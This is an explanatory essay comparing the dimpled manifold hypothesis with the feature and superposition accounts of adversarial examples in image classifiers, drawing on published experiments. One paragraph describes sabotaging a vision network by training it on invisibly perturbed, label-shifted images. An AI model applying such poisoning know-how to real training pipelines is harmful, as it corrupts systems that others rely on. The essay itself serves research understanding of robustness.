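A common surface would be enough if the codimension were 1, because there would be only two directions off the surface and two networks would often use the same one for the same class. With the 2,944 perpendicular directions assumed for CIFAR-10, the shape of the surface alone doesn't determine which one a network uses for "cat", and independent choices would almost never match. Ordinary L2 perturbations fooled Nakkiran's fresh networks 82.5% of the time, so something in the data must influence which directions networks use.

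The features account directly explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on the same kind of images learn many of the same predictive patterns, so an attack that reverses a pattern in one network affects the others. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues made a fixed-scheme training set with a ResNet-50 and trained five other designs of network on it. The designs that learned most from this set were also, when trained normally, fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Engstrom and colleagues later found that Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they hardly transferred and networks learned almost nothing from them.

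Five designs is a small sample, and a design could score highly on both measures just because it is better at picking up fine detail. But Nakkiran's experiment keeps the design fixed and varies the perturbation, and it shows the same connection.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that adversarial examples built on robust networks transferred better than those built on ordinary ones. Either account could explain this. The paper argues that small patterns in images are entangled with large, visible ones, so an attack on a robust network changes both. Under the dimpled manifold hypothesis, perturbations from a robust network lie more along the data surface, where different networks have the same images to learn from.

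### Adversarial training with correct labels

The relabelling experiment can also be set up with correct labels. Class names are arbitrary, so one can rename "cat" as "bird", "deer" as "cat" and so on throughout the altered training set. Every image then has the label a person would give it, but the second network will label ordinary images one class off. Nakkiran points out that someone could sabotage training this way. Based on the results of Ilyas and colleagues, invisibly altering all the CIFAR-10 training images would make the network give ordinary images the shifted label 43.7% of the time.

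Training on adversarial images with correct labels doesn't by itself make a network robust. Standard adversarial training works because it keeps generating new attacks against the current network, so the network can't learn a fixed perturbation as a clue to the correct label.

Repeating the attack during training also matters in the dimpled account, which says that adversarial training deepens the dents. Suppose the attack runs only once and moves cats down and guacamole up. A new network can fit every label without deeper dents by swapping sides, with "cat" below the boundary and "guacamole" above it. The boundary then passes ε above the original cats and ε below the original guacamole. This solution fails only if the attack is repeated and moves the cats up as well. A network has many such solutions because there are thousands of perpendicular directions, so the boundary must stay away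 from the data in all of them.

If the dents do deepen, the gradient should turn toward the surface. The boundary gets farther away in directions off the surface, while its distance along the surface hardly changes. The score therefore becomes less steep off the surface but keeps about the same slope along it. The part of the gradient along the surface then makes up a larger share of the total, and perturbations begin to resemble the target class. Shamir and colleagues use this to explain a 2018 result from Tsipras and colleagues, in which large steps along a robust network's gradient made images look like another class. Shamir's group expects training with random noise to have a similar effect, because most of any random vector is also off the surface.

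Their CIFAR-10 measurements allow a rough prediction. The norm ratio R was 5.59, so about 3% of the perturbation's squared length was on-manifold. If adversarial training makes the score three times less steep off the surface and leaves its steepness along the surface unchanged, R falls to about 2.1 and the on-manifold share rises to 23%. An R of 2.1 would be far below the chance baseline of 4.9, so the change should be easy to detect even with a mediocre estimate of the surface.

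Measurements of gradients agree with the direction of this change. Beomsu Kim, Junghoon Seo and Taegyun Jeon argued in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) that adversarial training keeps a network's gradients closer to the image manifold, and that this is why the gradients look more meaningful to people. Suraj Srinivas, Sebastian Bordt and Himabindu Lakkaraju proved in *Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) that if a model is more robust off the manifold than on it, its gradients lie approximately along the manifold. They found this pattern in networks made robust by adversarial training, added noise or a penalty on gradient size.

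They also showed that an ideal classifier, one that knows the true probability of each class, is more robust off the manifold than on it. This is in tension with the idea that a steep score off the manifold helps a network, but doesn't contradict it, because the dimpled manifold hypothesis concerns what is easy to learn and an ideal classifier doesn't need to learn.

The features account also implies that the gradient should turn. Ilyas and colleagues prove a version of this for two bell-shaped clusters with the same spread. If the centres are at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with a variance of 1 in the first direction and 0.0025 in the second, the second direction separates the classes better, because each centre is two standard deviations from zero in that direction and one in the other. The best ordinary classifier divides each coordinate of the centre by the variance in that direction, so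 its gradient points along (1, 40), about 83° from the line that joins the centres.

Robust training replaces each variance σ by

σ/2 + 1/λ + √(σ/λ + σ²/4),

where 1/λ is zero without an attack and grows with the attack's size. At 1/λ = 0.1, the variances become about 1.19 and 0.117. The gradient then points along roughly (0.84, 0.85), only 40° from the line between the centres. The network has given up most of its reliance on a predictive feature that was easy to reverse, and no dents are involved, because both boundaries are straight lines. In more than two dimensions the guarantee is weaker and covers only the least favourable position of the centres.

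We therefore can't use the gradient's alignment to choose between the accounts, which differ on what else adversarial training changes. Shamir and colleagues hold that it produces much the same boundary as ordinary training, except for the depth of its dents. The rival view is that it teaches the network to rely on different patterns in the images.

In *Explaining the Role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (2025), Enes Altinisik and colleagues argue that training on off-manifold examples improves robustness, while training on on-manifold examples improves accuracy on new data. In vision models and in language models that generate text, the data have a low intrinsic dimension (the dimension k of a surface through them) in the early layers, so attacks there tend to leave the surface. In language models that only encode text, the low dimension appears in later layers. This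 matches the observation that adversarial training makes vision models more robust but somewhat less accurate, and has little effect on the robustness or accuracy of encoders.

Their work supports the general idea that the gap between n and k matters, but not dimples in particular. A smaller k makes every direction, including random ones, more likely to be off-manifold.

Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is a better test of "different features" against "deeper dents", because it passes robustness from one network to another through images alone. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they took a different, randomly chosen image and altered it until an adversarially trained network represented the two nearly the same way in its last layer before the output. They gave the altered image the training image's label. Then they trained a new network on the altered images in the ordinary way,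 without attacks. As a control, they made a second set of images using an ordinary network's representations.

| Training | Unaltered test images | Under attack, L2 limit 0.25 | Under attack, L2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on images from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on images from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

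The network in the third row wasn't trained to keep its boundary away from the data, yet it kept 48% accuracy under an attack that left the ordinary network with under 5%. The features account predicts this, since the robust network's representation leaves out the patterns that a small change can reverse. Under the dimpled manifold hypothesis, a network trained in the ordinary way should make shallow dents around whatever surface its training images lie on. A defender could answer that the new images lie on a surface of a different shape, which happens to need deeper dents. The defender would then have to explain which property of the shape matters, and why the control images, made by the same procedure, don't have it.

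## Which other measurements count against the hypothesis?

The most direct evidence against the hypothesis comes from measuring the distance to the decision boundary in different directions. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary is close in the directions in which images vary most and far away in those in which they hardly vary, roughly the reverse of what we would expect from dimples. Most of the work in this section predates the hypothesis or doesn't address it, so its relevance depends on how closely each experiment's conditions match those the hypothesis assumes.

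### Where the boundary is near

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a version of DeepFool that can move an image only within a chosen subspace. They began with artificial data in 100 dimensions, where one direction determined the label and the other 99 contained random noise. A network with ten hidden layers classified every test point correctly.

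| Directions the attack could use | Median distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| The label direction | 2.5 |
| All 99 others | 12.4 |
| Three random directions | 27.9 |
| Three random directions perpendicular to the label direction | 102 |

If the score is nearly linear over these distances, it changes about 50 times as fast along the label direction as along a typical other direction. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that networks form boundaries only along directions that carry information about the label.

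This result counts less against the hypothesis than it seems to, because the hypothesis is about directions that the training examples don't train the network to ignore. Here the data vary in all 100 directions, so none of them is off-manifold, and training on the noise makes the network ignore 99 of them.

An image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading (low frequencies) to fine grain (high frequencies), and natural images vary mostly in the broad patterns. In experiments on MNIST and ImageNet, the decision boundary was close to the images in low-frequency directions and much further away in high-frequency ones. On CIFAR-10, the distance was fairly even across all frequencies. This agrees with Shamir and colleagues' norm ratios, which exceeded chance only on CIFAR-10.

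To check that the pattern came from the data rather than the network's design, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the high and low frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the near and far directions swapped too, though not perfectly.

A defender can reply that low-frequency directions may still lead off the manifold. Adding a faint blotch of shading to a photograph of a cat need not produce another natural photograph. The hypothesis requires the score to be steep in only a few off-manifold directions, enough to give each pair of classes an "up" and a "down", and these could all be low-frequency. The measurements do count against a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which the score is steep in every direction along which images barely vary.

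### Emptying three-quarters of the directions

In another experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the higher frequencies from every CIFAR-10 training image. This kept 16 × 16 patterns per colour, or 768 directions, and set the other 2,304 to zero. The filtered images therefore lie on a flat surface, but no single flat cut separates the ten classes, so the hypothesis predicts dimples. But a network trained on these images became almost insensitive to changes in the zeroed directions. It still classified 89.67% of ordinary test images correctly.

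The best reply is that L2 regularisation erased the steepness. The team trained its CIFAR-10 networks for 50 epochs with a regularisation strength of 0.0005 and a step size that peaked at 0.21. It also used momentum, which carries part of each step into the next and makes steps about ten times as effective. With these settings, a weight that the loss never affects would shrink to roughly 1/30,000 of its starting value over almost 20,000 steps. Shamir and colleagues' settings for MNIST would have shrunk such a weight by only about 1%.

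A follow-up experiment suggests that regularisation is only part of the explanation. The team trained a network on two filtered copies of CIFAR-10, one with only low frequencies and one with only high frequencies, then continued for 30 epochs on the low-frequency copy alone. The boundary moved far away in high-frequency directions, and accuracy on the high-frequency images fell from 57% to 10%, no better than guessing. If the other settings were unchanged, regularisation alone would have shrunk a weight that the extra training didn't otherwise affect to just under a quarter of its original size.

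Training probably accounts for the rest. These networks are convolutional, so they apply the same small filters across the whole image. Training on low-frequency images can change filters that also respond to high frequencies. The theorem by Melamed and colleagues covers only fully connected networks, in which weights perpendicular to the data stay fixed, so their explanation of steepness may not apply to the networks people use for photographs.

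### A boundary that runs along the data

The 2020 study also contains a result that favours the hypothesis. Twelve groups of points alternated between two classes along a line, with neighbouring groups 10 apart. One class lay a small distance ε off the line in a second direction, and the other lay ε off it in the opposite direction. The remaining 98 directions contained noise.

A network can separate these classes with walls between neighbouring groups, about 5 away from each group. It can also use a single flat boundary along the line, with one class a distance ε above it and the other ε below. The networks learned walls when ε was below 0.2. Above 0.5, they switched abruptly to the flat boundary, even though it was about ten times closer to the data than walls would have been. Every network classified new points perfectly, so overfitting doesn't explain which boundary it learned.

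The switch fits Shamir and colleagues' argument that a boundary running along the data is easier to learn. But the small shift predicts the label, so the features account also explains the result, by treating the shift as a non-robust feature. With no shift, the network's boundary formed walls instead of the dimples the hypothesis predicts. The team used no explicit regularisation, so it can't explain the walls.

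The walls count against the claim that training builds steepness because it is useful. They don't count against the claim that steepness is left over from the starting weights, because under that theorem the leftover slope in a single direction out of 100 is small.

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave similarly mixed results. The attacks used in training changed mostly low frequencies, but the boundary moved away from the images most in high-frequency directions. This is hard to describe as the same boundary with deeper dents, because dents should deepen in the directions the attacks push.

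A smaller intervention did produce something like a dent. The team replaced 100 CIFAR-10 training images with adversarial versions, kept the correct labels, and briefly retrained the network. The boundary moved much farther away from those 100 images in the direction of the original attack, but moved far less around 1,000 other images. Networks can evidently bend their boundaries around individual examples, as the dimpling phase requires.

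### Errors on a surface that is known exactly

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, showed that adversarial examples can lie on the data surface. Their two classes were concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

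They then ran PGD, but after each step they rescaled the point to its original distance from the centre so that it stayed on its own sphere. This attack found misclassified points on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The reason is that on a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point is close to any region that isn't extremely small. Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance to its nearest error is at most about

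Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. An error rate of 1% gives 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. Even one error in ten million gives only 0.23. The bound holds for every classifier, however it was trained, and the networks they measured came close to it.

The cause was easier to see in a simpler network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid. This network classifies every point correctly if each of the ellipsoid's 500 axes has a suitable length. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but more than half of the axes had the wrong length. For a typical point, the errors along different axes cancel out, but an attacker only has to find a point where they don't. With unlimited training data, the same network learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples.

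These results show that off-manifold directions alone can't fully explain adversarial examples. They are much weaker evidence about whether such directions matter for photographs. A sphere in 500 dimensions has 499 on-manifold directions and one off-manifold direction, so its codimension is 1 and it lacks the spare directions that the dimpled account depends on. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell studied the opposite case, using circles, and found that networks became more vulnerable as the codimension grew.

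A rough calculation with the sphere bound suggests that ordinary test errors could account for on-manifold adversarial examples in CIFAR-10, but that the much closer off-manifold ones would need another explanation. CIFAR-10 photographs are about 19 apart on average, like random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 13.4. Suppose they were spread evenly over a 128-dimensional sphere of that radius. For a network with 93% accuracy, the average distance from an image to the nearest error would then be at most about 1.75, measured along the surface. Shamir and colleagues' on-manifold attacks on CIFAR-10 needed to move images about 1.9, but their unrestricted attacks needed only 0.3.

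The agreement with 1.9 is partly luck, because the result depends heavily on the assumed dimension. With 20 dimensions instead of 128, the bound would be about 4.4. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, also cautions that real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, and says such bounds probably don't explain practical adversarial examples by themselves.

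Koulakis and Seibold have generated image collections that provide better test surfaces. The images have 64 × 64 pixels but vary in at most four known ways, so the surfaces have the high codimension that the hypothesis requires (over 4,000). So far they have used these collections to study how well other methods recover a surface, and they leave classifiers to future work.

*In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) comes closer to such a test. It describes a graphics program that renders objects under known camera and lighting conditions, so that an attack can search for errors without leaving the distribution of the training images. But moving a camera or a lamp can change every pixel a lot, so these errors differ from the ones the hypothesis is meant to explain, which come from tiny perturbations.

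### How large is a class region?

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* proposes that adversarial examples are close to every image because the region a network assigns to each class fills almost the whole input space. The paper defines the region for "cat" as all inputs the network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. To sample the region, the researchers start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence passes 90%.

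They then estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. One is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where the λs are the variances along the samples' main directions. If d directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is d. The other method compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest.

| CIFAR-10 | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
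|---|---|---|
| Inputs that a standard network assigns to one class | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Natural images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |

The paper's headline comparison, 3,060 dimensions against 20, takes one number from each column. With either method used consistently, the gap is still large.

These figures fit the dimpled picture and the old picture equally well, so the dimension of a class region can't distinguish between them. In the dimpled picture, Shamir and colleagues describe a half-space of pseudo-guacamole beneath the cats, and a half-space has as many dimensions as the space it divides. In the old picture, a region between vertical walls that runs from floor to ceiling also has full dimension. So does the high-confidence region of any classifier whose confidence changes continuously, because if the classifier is more than 90% confident about an image, it stays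 above 90% for all sufficiently small changes in every direction.

Critics have also objected that the estimates compare different kinds of sets. People still recognize a cat through faint noise, so the set of images they would label "cat" also has full dimension, even though the set of cat photographs does not. Another objection is that full dimension doesn't imply large volume. A tangle of thin tubes can have full dimension and pass close to every image, yet fill almost none of the space.

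The choice of starting point may matter even more. Random noise with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 already has a participation ratio close to 3,072 and a variance of 1/12, or about 0.08, in every direction. For standard networks, the paper reports variances clustered around 0.1. These networks become confident after only a small change to the noise, so the samples probably still have nearly the dimension they started with. One critic instead started from images of a single colour and got estimates of about 3 and 13.

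The same problem affects the paper's main test. As robustness rose across 18 networks, the estimated dimension fell, to a participation ratio of about 250 for the most robust ones, and the distance from random noise to the class region grew. The paper counts these as two confirmed predictions, but the trends are closely linked, because a sample that has to travel further also keeps less of the original noise.

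Still, the trend is a mild problem for the dimpled account of adversarial training. If robust networks differ from ordinary ones mainly in the depth of their dimples, it isn't obvious why their outputs on random noise, which is very far from any photograph, should change so much.

The size of class regions is also inadequate as a rival explanation. The paper's simplified model treats a class region as an ellipsoid. As the region's dimension rises to 3,072, the squared distance from a random point to the region drops from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is still more than twenty times the average adversarial distance in Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attacks.

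### Moving images back onto the manifold

If adversarial perturbations stick out of the data manifold, moving a perturbed image to the nearest point on the manifold should remove the perturbation. Shamir and colleagues proposed this defence in the first version of their paper, but conceded that the available methods removed only part of the perturbation.

Researchers have tried several kinds of projection. One passes the image through an autoencoder. Another searches for the closest image that a generative network can produce. The most recent adds random noise to the image, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator trained for that task.

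These defences all work fairly well against an attacker who doesn't know about them. The real test is an attack on the projection and the classifier together, which defences based on autoencoders and earlier generative networks mostly failed. Diffusion-based defences have held up better, but stronger attacks have repeatedly shown them to be less robust than first claimed. The leading entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, use adversarial training instead. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* notes that these entries often use diffusion models too, but to generate extra training images.

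Even if the projection were perfect, an attacker who knew about it could still use on-manifold attacks, but these need perturbations several times larger than usual. The hypothesis therefore predicts that projection would make the model much more robust, but not immune.

Real projections can also magnify a small change. If a point is 0.1 from the centre of a circle of radius 1, moving it sideways by 0.01 moves the nearest point on the circle by about 0.1, ten times as far. In general, projection is safe from this magnification only for points much closer to the surface than the surface's *reach*, the largest distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the surface. Nobody knows the reach of the surface of natural images.

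Autoencoders also only roughly approximate a projection. Koulakis and Seibold trained one on their four-dimensional image collection and found that its error shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of samples, or more slowly. Halving the error would therefore take at least about 16 times as many images, even though the surface is far simpler than that of photographs.

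For these reasons, the failure of a defence doesn't by itself refute the hypothesis. Examining the projected image after a successful attack would help show why the defence failed. If the image is a natural-looking cat with no trace of the perturbation, and the classifier still labels it guacamole, then the error is on the manifold and dimples don't explain it. If some of the perturbation remains, or the projection has turned the cat into something else, then the estimated manifold is at fault.

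A successful defence would be weak evidence too, because both accounts predict that a good projection helps. On the features account, it helps because projection tends to blur fine detail, and many non-robust features are fine detail.

### Features that share directions inside the network

A newer explanation concerns the network's internal representations rather than the input space. Researchers who study these representations often assume that a network represents each feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the activity of one of its layers. A layer with 500 units has room for only 500 perpendicular directions, but it can represent more features if their directions overlap slightly, as long as only a few features are present at once. This is called superposition.

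An attacker can exploit overlap between features. If the direction for "wheel" overlaps a little with those for many other features, slightly activating all of them at once makes the network respond as if a wheel were present. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that natural images rarely activate features in such combinations, but an attacker can. It adds that crowding is common in practice. ResNet-18, for example, sorts images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes using only 512 numbers.

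*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the idea on a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 units and then approximately reconstructs them. If the network packs all 100 features evenly, and we ignore the final ReLU, an attacker who can change every input feature can raise the network's output for one chosen feature √(100/20), or about 2.2, times as fast as by changing that feature alone. Four-fifths of the perturbation's squared length goes into unrelated features, which would explain why perturbations look meaningless.

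Gorton and Lewis controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature appeared in the data. When features were rarer, the network packed in more of them and became more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped when features were arranged in pairs pointing in opposite directions. They also found that adversarial training reduced superposition.

The evidence from a realistic network is less direct, because nobody knows how to control superposition there. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet-18 that differed in robustness. A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The activity of more robust networks was easier to reconstruct, which the researchers take as a sign of less superposition. But a robust network may discard fine detail, which would also leave less to reconstruct.

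Unlike the dimpled manifold hypothesis, superposition implies that adversarial training should change which features a network represents. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training makes a network abandon non-robust features, which leaves it fewer features to represent. It finds that the abandoned features overlapped more with others than the retained ones did. This explanation combines superposition with Ilyas and colleagues' account and conflicts with the view that adversarial training only deepens dents.

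The two explanations also differ on what should make a network more vulnerable. Under superposition, vulnerability depends on the number of features relative to the size of the network's layers, so a wider layer that represents the same features should be more robust. Under the dimpled manifold hypothesis, vulnerability depends on the number of spare directions around the data. Adding blank pixels to every image creates spare directions without adding features, so it should make a network more vulnerable only under the second explanation. Haldar and colleagues found that grey borders around MNIST digits made a network easier to fool, which favours the dimpled manifold hypothesis.

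Superposition can't be necessary for adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier for 3s and 7s has no hidden layer in which features could overlap, yet small changes to each pixel make it misclassify images.
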